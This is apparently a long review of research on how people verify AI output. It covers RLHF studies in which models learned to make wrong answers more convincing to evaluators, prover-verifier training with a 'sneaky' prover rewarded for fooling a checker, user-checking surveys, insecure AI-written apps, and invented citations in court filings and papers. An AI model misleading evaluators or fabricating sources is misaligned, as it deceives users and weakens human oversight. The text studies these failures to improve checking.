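Hou and colleagues also tested how four AI judges react to damaged references. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference for the answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges couldn't open the links. Training with such judges would therefore push a model harder to produce tidy references than to link to the right page.

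### Do people approve more wrong answers after RLHF?

Wen and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to find. They trained two small models of about seven billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. People then judged answers the models gave before and after training, without knowing which was which.

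For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. They could see the passage and the model's argument about it, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

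| Task and source of the reward | Change in all approvals | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks, but people approved their answers more often. The paper's headline figures of 24.1% and 18.3% are the percentage-point rises in the first and last rows. The paper calls approvals of wrong answers "false positives", meaning missed errors, not false alarms. After the models were trained, people rejected or doubted 35% of wrong reading answers, down from 59%, and 52% of wrong programs, down from 70%. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after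 training.

Evaluators used the full three minutes for both sets of reading answers and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), so less effort doesn't explain the change. After training, the reading model's false arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One faulty program from the trained model passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's version passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test.

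The programming result is weaker evidence about human ratings than the paper's title suggests. The researchers didn't have enough ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. They had noticed that people typically write two or three simple tests, and the reward matched people's judgments nearly as well as those judgments matched each other. Still, training a model with this reward would be expected to make it better at passing easy tests.

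### A challenge to the experiment

The reading result has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model was not given the stories that the questions were about. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in roughly 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and learned to argue for it.

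They then used the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes to train a newer model, Llama 3.1, with the full stories and a few other changes. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text alone is therefore not enough to produce the original result, and the older model or another detail of the training must have contributed.

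Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the experiment or the reading task with the other reward. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't retrain the programming model. They accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback, but they doubt the experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary RLHF.

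Their criticism mostly doesn't affect the findings about people. The evaluators had the full passages and still approved far more wrong answers when the arguments were more convincing. This is good evidence that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and that people under time pressure won't notice, but it is poor evidence that a well-run training process would produce such a model. A better model would also make fewer errors, but nobody has shown whether the remaining ones would be easier or harder to catch.

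### Rewarding answers that are easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers, and a smaller model, the verifier, judged them.

In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the prover in two roles. It got the highest reward for convincing the verifier with right solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier learned from both kinds of solution, so it practiced on increasingly subtle errors.

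In the helpful role, unlike in ordinary RLHF, the scoring rule ranks every right solution above every wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is. Persuasiveness counts only among right solutions, so the model gains nothing by defending an error. Ideally, the verifier would accept every helpful solution and reject every wrong one. The paper proves that a stable outcome of the game corresponds to this ideal if the prover can be any function. Real language models don't meet that condition, so the researchers aimed only for an approximation.

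As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately, although no person took part in the training. Checking therefore became easier because of the helpful training, not because of practice at spotting tricks. The sneaky results also support the general concern about RLHF, because a model rewarded for fooling a weak checker got better at fooling people.

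A model trained only to get the right answer was more accurate than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". A more legible model may still be the better choice. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and its user catches 30% of the errors, while a more legible model is right 90% of the time and its user catches 80%. The user misses errors in 3.5% of the first model's answers but only 2% of the second's. However, the user has to correct or redo 8% of the second model's answers instead of 1.5%. The second model is better if an undetected error would do serious harm and the user has some way to fix the errors they find.

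Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver only for accuracy, then train a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. The translator doesn't have to find the answer, so training it for legibility need not make the solver less accurate. They say they aim to help less capable AI systems check the work, and the rewritten solutions won't necessarily be easier for human non-experts to check.

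This method is also unusually easy to apply to school mathematics, because each problem has a known answer that a program can compare with the model's. A promotional-code box has no correct result to compare against until someone decides which goods the discount covers, and a research report may never have one. Without a way to tell right from wrong during training, developers would have to rely on what the checker finds convincing, which is the weakness they were trying to remove.

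## What users say they check and what usage records show

Making answers easy to check helps only the people who check them. In surveys, most people say they check. Records of what people click and type show much less checking, but these records leave out many of the places where people could check.

### What the public reports

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. The sample matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. People who used AI were about as aware of its mistakes as people who didn't.

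The researchers also asked people to say in their own words whether they check AI results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least some of the time, including 13% who said they always check. Another 24% said they check rarely or never. A quarter of all 890 mentioned comparing the output with other sources, often through a search engine. Some people opened the links the AI had given, asked an expert or tried another AI tool. Others looked at whether the output answered their question and had the right tone. People who say they check can therefore mean anything from tracing a figure to its source to reading quickly for grammar.

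About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that hard-to-spot errors won't prompt such a check.

Most of the reasons people gave for not checking fit the cost-benefit account. Some used AI only for fun, so an error would do them no harm. Others had found it accurate, and one had checked at first but stopped as their trust grew. Time was another reason: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one person wrote. But some people misjudged how likely errors were, like the respondent who trusted AI because it can draw on the entire internet. Others were willing to check but wanted to be told how.

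Surveys like this probably overstate checking, because "yes" sounds responsible and someone who has looked up two AI answers in a year can say it truthfully.

### Confidence and checking at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) reports that workers who were more confident in the AI said they evaluated its output less critically, while those who were more confident in their own ability said they evaluated it more critically. The workers' effort had also shifted from producing work to checking the AI's work and fitting it into their own. Some said lack of time limited how critically they could think.

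In this survey, low confidence in one's own ability and high confidence in the AI's were both associated with less scrutiny, and non-experts often have both. This doesn't prove that confidence in an AI makes people check less, because they may trust it most on simple tasks, where there is less to check.

O'Brien and colleagues asked similar questions of researchers who write code, most of them at US universities. In summer 2025, each researcher described one recent task they had given to an AI and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. Most used ChatGPT, and few used agents that can run and repair their own code. The 506 accounts mentioned these checks:

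| How the researcher checked the AI's work | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain its code | 2.8% |
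| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Worked out the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a second AI | 0.4% |

An account could mention several checks, and people probably left some out, so the true shares may be higher. Code that runs without an error can still have a silent defect. Whether a quick look is enough depends on the task. One researcher described a chart as "literally visually validated", which is reasonable if the AI only changed the colours. If the code also filtered the data, the chart could look correct with half the data missing.

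The better checks used something the AI hadn't produced. One researcher made two small data files with easily worked-out answers and ran the code on them. Another used a small dataset with a known result. A non-expert can sometimes do the same, as the shop owner could with old receipts.

The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was almost unrelated to how many checks they described (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). A real link between checking and confidence may not show up in short written accounts. But the result fits the coding experiments, in which people felt sure about code whose defects they had missed.

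### Knowing the risks without being able to check

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who build software by describing what they want to an AI. A third had no programming training, a third were novices and a third were professionals. They rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5, and the table gives the median for each group:

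| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| AI code is often fragile or error-prone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| I test or review AI code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If an error occurs, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the AI's code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

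The differences between professionals and non-developers were statistically significant only for the last two statements. Non-developers were about as wary of AI code as professionals but reported being less able to deal with its problems. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI code before using it. Non-developers reported checking less often, and some said they never check, which no professional said.

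In every group, at least half agreed that they test or review the code carefully, and at least half agreed that they usually run it once to see if it works. Some of them may consider running the code once to be a careful test.

Lower stakes could explain part of the gap in checking. About 65% of the non-developers used AI to build hobby projects and 28% used it for work, compared with 35% and 69% of the professionals. Someone making a game for fun has less reason to check the code. But lower stakes don't explain why non-developers more often gave up because they couldn't understand the code.

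Practice may matter more than training or job title. In a survey of 162 people by Fawzy and colleagues, those who said they spent more time coding without AI also said they checked AI code more often. After adjusting for this and for people's use of AI, the researchers found no clear differences between groups with different training or job titles. However, the groups differed so much in how often they coded without AI that a survey of this size can't separate the role of practice from that of training or job title well. The survey also didn't test whether anyone could find a bug.

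### How students gave up checking and started again

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 software engineering students whose teams spent a term building a web application with AI. Many were new to the programming tools they needed. In focus groups after the project, a moderator asked what they did when the AI gave them information they couldn't validate. One student said they would try to keep going. Another said "Cross your fingers", and four others nodded. Nobody on that student's team had felt they knew more than the AI, so they saw no reason to distrust it.

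Some students turned to a second AI. One was short of time and tried another model, which gave similar answers. Another switched models after the first repeatedly failed to fix a database request, and the second found the cause immediately. That student could tell the new answer was right because the request worked. Without such a test, a second model's answer is much weaker evidence if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

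Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a second AI agrees with 72 of the right ones. If the second AI also agrees with one of the 20 wrong answers, about 99% of the answers they agree on are right. If it agrees with ten of the wrong answers, that falls to 88%.

Other students kept checking the AI's work or learned to check it. One had already used the same tools in a work placement and reviewed everything the AI wrote. During the course, the teaching staff relaxed the deadlines and taught students to work more carefully. The AI wrote a plan, the team reviewed it, and the AI then wrote the code in small steps that the team could test. One student said the lighter workload left time to research things instead of just asking the AI to do them.

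The study can't separate the effects of the extra time, the teaching and the students' growing experience. Cassee and colleagues also didn't count how many students gave up checking. But the accounts show how people can know they should check and still not do it, because they are short of time and don't know what a right answer would look like.

### What chat logs record

Chat logs don't rely on people's sometimes exaggerated accounts of their own diligence, but they contain only what people type. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 in which users exchanged several messages with Claude. AI classifiers marked whether the user did each of 11 things, such as specifying a format or questioning the model's reasoning. Of these conversations, 1,209 produced artifacts, including code, documents and interactive tools.

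Users who were getting an artifact were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and provide examples (13.4). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question the model's reasoning (3.1).

Gaps this large would rarely occur by chance in samples of this size, but their practical importance depends on how common each behaviour is. A drop of 3.7 percentage points would remove more than a third of fact checks if users checked facts in 10% of the other conversations, but less than a tenth if they did so in 40%.

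Users also refined artifacts more often through follow-up messages, by 9.7 percentage points. Across all conversations, users were 5.6 times as likely to challenge Claude's reasoning when they made such refinements. The extra refinement should therefore have led to more questioning, but users questioned Claude's reasoning less often.

One possible reason, according to Anthropic, is that people see no need to question a polished artifact because it looks finished. Another is that factual accuracy matters less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen, than in a legal analysis. People may also test artifacts outside the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

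A classifier might even count the result of an outside test as refinement instead of fact-checking, for example when the shop owner tries the discount and writes back that the total hasn't changed. The drop in pointing out missing context may also be partly good news, because users who explain more at the start leave less out.

The sample leaves out people who took the first reply and left. They didn't question it in the chat, though some may have checked it elsewhere. The general pattern therefore shows only that people question artifacts less within longer conversations, not how often they accept an artifact unchecked.

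### How often people open the sources

Browsing records can show whether people open an AI's sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let software monitor their devices. These adults visited Google search pages about 91,000 times that month. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary at the top of the page.

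On search pages with an AI summary, people clicked on a source cited in the summary on only about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with a summary (26% compared with 16%). These differences remained after adjusting for the wording of the search and people's individual habits, though the study can't show that the summaries caused them.

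The 1% figure probably misses some clicks. Chapekis and colleagues counted a click only if the person opened one of the first three sources next. They also collected the summaries in April, and some may have changed by then. But the true figure would have to be many times higher to match the experiments on citations. Participants in those experiments knew researchers wanted them to judge the answers, which may have made them more careful than usual.

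Users who don't click a summary's sources haven't always failed to check it. Someone who looks up the length of a film may not need a source, and someone who doubts the summary can open an ordinary search result below it.

In a 2026 Reuters Institute survey, 42% of people who get news from chatbots said they always or often click through from the chatbot, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports 4% from the same survey, but as a share of all respondents in 27 countries or regions. The two figures are compatible, because only about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. Among chatbot users who do click, 44% said they do so to verify facts.

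### Flaws in apps that people have published

The finished work can also contain evidence about checking. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for security flaws in apps that AI had written almost entirely. They started with 74,800 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that contained traces of Claude Code or the app builder Lovable, and kept 38,078 after removing those that were too small, too large, poorly documented or not applications.

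They then kept only the 9,041 projects that an AI had started and in which it had made at least 90% of the recorded changes and written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 8,695 were web apps, and 984 of those were live on the internet. They chose 200 of the live apps at random.

Two AI agents, each using two sets of security instructions, produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. The researchers merged duplicates, used another agent to test whether the flaws could be exploited, and reviewed the remaining cases by hand. They confirmed 1,186 flaws and rated about two-thirds of them as critical or high in severity. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one confirmed flaw.

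Because the 200 apps were a random sample, the true share among all 984 is probably within about four points of 91%. But apps with public code may differ from those with private code, and the study doesn't show how many of the people who made these apps were non-experts.

In one app, the login code looked up a visitor's email address and let them in without checking the password. The AI had left a note in the code to add the check later. An owner who always typed the right password would never notice the flaw, but typing a wrong one would reveal it in seconds. Unfinished security work like this accounted for 50 of the flaws.

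The audit shows that these flaws reached the public, but not whether anyone looked for them. If one owner found and fixed four of an app's ten flaws before publishing it, and another published an app with six flaws without checking it, the audit would find six flaws in each. An owner might also notice a flaw and leave it in because the app is only a demonstration. To calculate a catch rate, researchers would need to know which flaws people had found before publication.

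Deng and colleagues also recreated the circumstances behind 70 of the flaws and gave the tasks to newer models. Given a short request like one a non-expert might write, GPT-5.6-Terra introduced the same or a similar flaw in 25.7% of runs. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut this to 11.0%, but detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%. The agent seemed to follow the detailed instructions too literally and use less of its own judgment about security. Users therefore still need to check the output even when they give the extra direction that Anthropic saw in artifact conversations.

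Asking the agent to review its changes made little difference, and 23.8% of runs still had flaws. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, at least half of every group agreed that they ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes. That may work for visible bugs, but the agent experiment gives little reason to rely on it for security.

### Why stated and recorded checking differ

Part of the gap arises because surveys usually count the people who check, while browsing records count how often they check. If 75% of people check one answer in 50 and the rest check none, 75% can truthfully say they check sometimes, but only 1.5% of answers are checked.

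That can't explain all of it. Chapekis and colleagues recorded a click on a cited source in about 1% of visits. If 13% of people opened a cited source every time, and used AI as much as everyone else, the figure would be at least 13%. If "often" means at least half the time, the 42% of chatbot news users who say they click always or often would open a source for at least 21% of all the answers that group receives.

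Some of the remaining difference may come from the products. People choose to ask a chatbot for news, while Google adds its summaries to searches whether people want them or not. Many people also check in other ways, such as a separate search, and some probably exaggerate how often they check. The figures come from different people using different products, so they can't show how much each explanation contributes.

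People who accurately report checking an output may still miss its errors. In the experiment with a coding agent, participants nearly always did more than the required checks but left most of the silent defects in place.

To reconcile the figures, researchers would need to compare what people say they checked with what they did to check the same outputs. With permission, they could record people's chats, browsing and test runs for a few weeks. Soon after people received some of the outputs, researchers could ask what they had checked. Experts could then look for errors in those outputs, to distinguish people who never checked from those who checked but missed an error.

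*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) describes a public dataset of 258,935 queries and 432,059 recorded interactions with Asta, a research assistant. Clicking a citation in Asta opens an excerpt from the cited paper, so researchers could use records of those clicks to measure how often users look at the evidence for a claim. For published apps, GitHub's change history could help fill the gap in the audit by revealing flaws that someone fixed before launch.

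## False citations that passed professional review

Browsing records suggest that people seldom open an AI's sources, but they don't show what happens when those people pass the work on. In the failures below, several professionals failed to catch an invented source, though any of them could have looked it up.

### Invented cases in court

The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers whose brief relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had kept defending the citations after the court questioned whether the cases existed.

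*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court dealt with AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Many of these cases don't involve professionals. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

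Opposing lawyers and judges are supposed to check the citations in a lawyer's filings. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia Court of Appeals opinion, describes a case in which these checks didn't happen in time. A husband had obtained a divorce in 2022 after notifying his wife only by a published notice. She asked the court to reopen the case, saying she had moved to Texas and he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The husband's lawyer filed a response citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist.

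The trial court refused to reopen the divorce, and its order relied on two of the seven cases. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order as well. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that judges in many state courts commonly have lawyers draft their orders. The judge was therefore in much the same position as someone deciding whether to sign a finished document from an AI.

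On appeal, the wife pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. The lawyer's brief did not address this and cited 15 cases, seven of them invented and four real but irrelevant. The lawyer cited one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees. In June 2025 the appeals court threw out the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed. The court suspected that AI had written the filings but made no finding about that, or about who had put the false cases into the order.

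Very little checking would have been enough to expose the false citations. Looking up any one of the seven cases in the first response would have done it. In the appeal brief, a random sample of three citations would have had an 88% chance of including at least one invented case.

Other courts have signed similar orders. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes another Georgia case, in which the plaintiff's attorney drafted the faulty order. The ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that a prosecutor in a Georgia murder case admitted using AI to draft the trial court's order denying the defendant a new trial.

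### How a false citation gains credibility

A dispute over a dog named Kyra shows how a false citation can become more convincing as it travels. The California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026) traces an invented case called *Marriage of Twigg* through these steps:

1. A blogger's article on Reddit called *Twigg* a "watershed" decision on custody.
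2. A paralegal sent the article to Munoz, who had the dog. She cited the case in a declaration to the court, and her lawyer, a cousin working for free, cited it in a letter.
3. The lawyer for Torres, her former partner, replied to the declaration without noticing that the case was fictitious.
4. Torres lost, and the court told his lawyer to write up the decision. The lawyer's draft cited *Twigg* and a second false case, and the court signed it.
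5. Torres appealed, and Munoz's lawyer cited both cases to the appeals court.

When Torres's side finally objected that the cases were invented, Munoz's lawyer insisted that *Twigg* was genuine and supplied a decision date and two more reference numbers, all false. The lawyer later conceded that some of the false information may have come from AI tools. Nobody established whether AI had invented *Twigg*. The appeals court fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000 but let the order stand, because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and hadn't objected in time.

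Munoz's lawyer explained that, since the cases were in the trial court's record, they seemed to have "already been vetted". In *Citation Laundering* (2026), James Mixon, an attorney at another California appeals court, thinks each person in the chain accepted the citation because the previous one had. But the lawyer gave this explanation while trying to avoid a fine, and had cited *Twigg* in the letter before the trial court's order existed. The order could explain why the lawyer trusted the case on appeal, but not why the lawyer trusted it in the first place.

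If reviewers do assume that someone else has already checked the citations, adding reviewers helps much less than it seems to. Suppose three people review a document and each has an independent 50% chance of looking up a false citation. It gets past all three 12.5% of the time. If the second and third reviewers look it up only 10% of the time because of this assumption, it gets past all three about 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is only slightly better than the 50% with one reviewer.

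This assumption can't explain every failure, however. *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer* (Volokh, 2026) describes *H. C. v. Contreras*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in May 2026. The mother's lawyer had checked the father's brief and promptly told the trial court that it contained fictitious cases, but the judge relied on one anyway.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

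In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report that it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to write. The report reviewed the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. It cited academic works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found the errors and alerted journalists. The Associated Press reported that Rudge first noticed a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was outside Crawford's field. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a generative AI system, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's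 substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

Expertise helped Rudge notice the error, but confirming it required much less. A non-expert probably wouldn't have found the book's title odd, but anyone at Deloitte or the department could have searched for it in a library catalogue. A rule to look up every source can therefore work for people who would never become suspicious on their own.

If a report's recommendations stay the same after some of its sources are removed, those sources may never have informed the recommendations, or there may have been other good evidence for them. A reader can't tell which from a corrected list of references like Deloitte's.

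### Invented references in research papers

Researchers can check published papers in bulk, whereas court cases and newspaper stories come to light one at a time. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight leading AI and computer security conferences. The team's software searched for each cited title and flagged 2,530 citations without a close match, which sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking by hand.

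More than half of the flagged citations turned out to be valid, and others pointed to websites or similar sources. The team confirmed 739 invalid citations in 604 papers, or 1.07% of all papers. Most were untraceable, meaning nobody could find the cited work, and the rest had serious errors, such as the wrong title.

AI didn't cause all of the invalid citations. An average of 0.89% of papers had one in 2020–2024, a period that began well before ChatGPT. The rate rose to 1.61% in 2025, or about 235 of 14,607 papers. At the earlier rate, about 130 would have had one. AI probably accounts for much of the difference, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

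People also copied errors from each other without AI. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper about a method called AugMix. Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on a peer-review website supplied that title.

Other audits have found invented references in papers that passed peer review:

- *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* analyses 100 invented citations that the company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. That was about 1% of the papers scanned, and three to five experts had reviewed each one.
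- *HalluCitation Matters* identified about 300 papers with invented references at conferences on language technology, with a sharp rise in 2025.
- At a computing education conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations*.
- Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* reports.

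The rates depend on the method. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a study by Russinovich and colleagues that found at least two likely invented references in about one in twenty papers accepted by NeurIPS and a leading security conference in 2025. That is about five times the rate in GPTZero's scan, even though GPTZero counted papers with just one invented reference.

### Why reviewers don't look references up

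Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and kept 94 responses. 41.5% said they had at some time pasted reference data from the internet without checking it, but only 13.8% did so often. Of the 30 who had recently reviewed papers for leading conferences, 60% said they skimmed the references and 16.7% said they didn't look at them.

Even the 23.3% who said they checked carefully may not have looked up the cited papers. Only two of the 30 reviewers frequently clicked on a reference's link to see whether the paper existed. When reviewers did examine the references, they most often looked for missing important work. Finding such omissions takes more expertise than checking whether a listed paper exists, which mostly requires a search engine.

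When asked who was primarily responsible for checking that references are genuine, 91.5% of respondents named the authors and 3.2% named the reviewers. This is consistent with reviewers leaving the job to someone else, but it doesn't show that they believe anyone has done it. About three-quarters of respondents thought peer review was poor at catching errors in references. A reviewer may know that nobody has checked and still feel that it isn't their job.

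Reviewers may also miss false citations because checking them takes too long. The papers had an average of 39 citations each, so at one minute per citation, a reviewer would spend 39 minutes on each paper. At the 2025 rate, one paper in 62 would have an invalid citation, so finding each faulty paper would take about 40 hours. Reviewers are also supposed to judge the methods and results, where an error may do more harm than a false reference. Naito argues that when submissions grow faster than reviewers' time, review becomes a formality, however conscientious the reviewers are.

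This excuses a peer reviewer much more than it excuses the lawyer in *Shahid*, who had 15 citations to check and a client depending on them. Authors can also check citations more easily than reviewers can, since they should already have the papers they cite.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a large study of references that don't exist, found substantially higher rates of them in papers by one author or a small team than in papers by larger teams. Perhaps a co-author is more likely than a reviewer to notice an unfamiliar reference, or perhaps larger teams use AI differently. The study can't separate these explanations, but its finding counts against a general rule that people check less when more of them share responsibility.

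### An ability that people didn't use

The marketing professionals who missed flaws in an AI's data analysis had been looking for them, and the programmers who left silent defects in place had nearly always run extra checks. By contrast, the lawyers and reviewers in these cases mostly didn't check the cited sources, though they were well able to. Training them to recognise errors would do little good if they never open the source. They need a reason to check, a clear rule about who is responsible for checking, or a tool that checks for them.

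Knowing about the risk doesn't always stop lawyers from citing made-up cases. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that a filing had cited a made-up case, promised that it wouldn't happen again, and cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

Searching for a cited case by name can also fail to expose a false citation. The second false case in the dispute over Kyra was *Marriage of Teegarden*, but a real case of that name concerns financial support for a sick husband, not pets. Someone who searched for the name would have found the real case and might have stopped there. Four of the irrelevant citations in *Shahid* also led to real cases. Catching these errors requires reading the case, and someone without legal training might not understand what it decided.

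### What documented failures leave out

Courts are unusually good at exposing false citations because filings are often public and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to find mistakes. Deloitte's errors came to light because the department published the report and an expert happened to read it. If a company commissions a similar report for its own managers, there may be no outside reader to notice the errors.

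Some errors are also much easier to discover than others. Suppose that 1,000 filings cite an invented case and another 1,000 misstate what a real case decided. If courts discover half of the first kind and 5% of the second, the records will contain 500 invented cases and 50 misstatements. Someone reading those records would wrongly conclude that invented cases were ten times as common as misstatements.

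Charlotin's database has no denominator either, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many contained false citations, or how many of those a colleague caught before filing. The audits of research papers do have one, the number of papers examined, but most of those papers had already passed review, so the audits can't show what share of faulty papers reviewers stopped. Reviewers and moderators evidently stop some, since *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found higher rates of invented references among papers that moderators had rejected from a major preprint site.

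This makes trends hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right about invented cases, although courts often rule months after a filing and he may add some recent decisions later. But the database could show much the same decline if AI models now invent fewer cases but misstate real ones as often as before.

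## Trials of sources, explanations, warnings and forced pauses

The lawyers and reviewers who passed along false citations could have looked them up but didn't. Designers of AI products have tried to help by putting evidence next to an answer, having the AI explain the answer, warning people about mistakes, or making people pause to think before accepting it. A good aid raises the catch rate without raising the false alarm rate much, takes little time, and doesn't leave people more confident than they should be. Few trials report all four measures, and an aid can do well on one and badly on another.

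### Whole articles, passages and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to help people check facts that an AI had extracted from a document. Researchers and lawyers use AI this way, for example to fill in a table from hundreds of papers. 162 people in the US each judged 15 answers, five from each of three news articles about threatened animals. The answers covered where a study took place, what technology it used, what threatened the animal, what the study found and what it recommended.

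About 30% of the answers were wrong. The AI's own answers had all been right, so the researchers asked it to write plausible wrong ones. For example, it wrote that scientists studying the capercaillie, a large grouse, had used drones with thermal cameras, when they had actually used motion-activated cameras.

One group of 54 people could open and search the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The third saw a language model's explanation but not the article.

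Irons and colleagues report how often people judged correctly and how often they accepted an answer. These two figures are enough to work out the catch rate. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, then

catch rate = ½ + (accuracy − acceptance rate) / 2*w*

People with the whole article were 85.7% accurate and accepted 71.5% of answers, so they caught about 74% of the wrong ones. The same arithmetic gives the other rates in this table:

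| What people could see | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Time per answer | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds | 4.2 |
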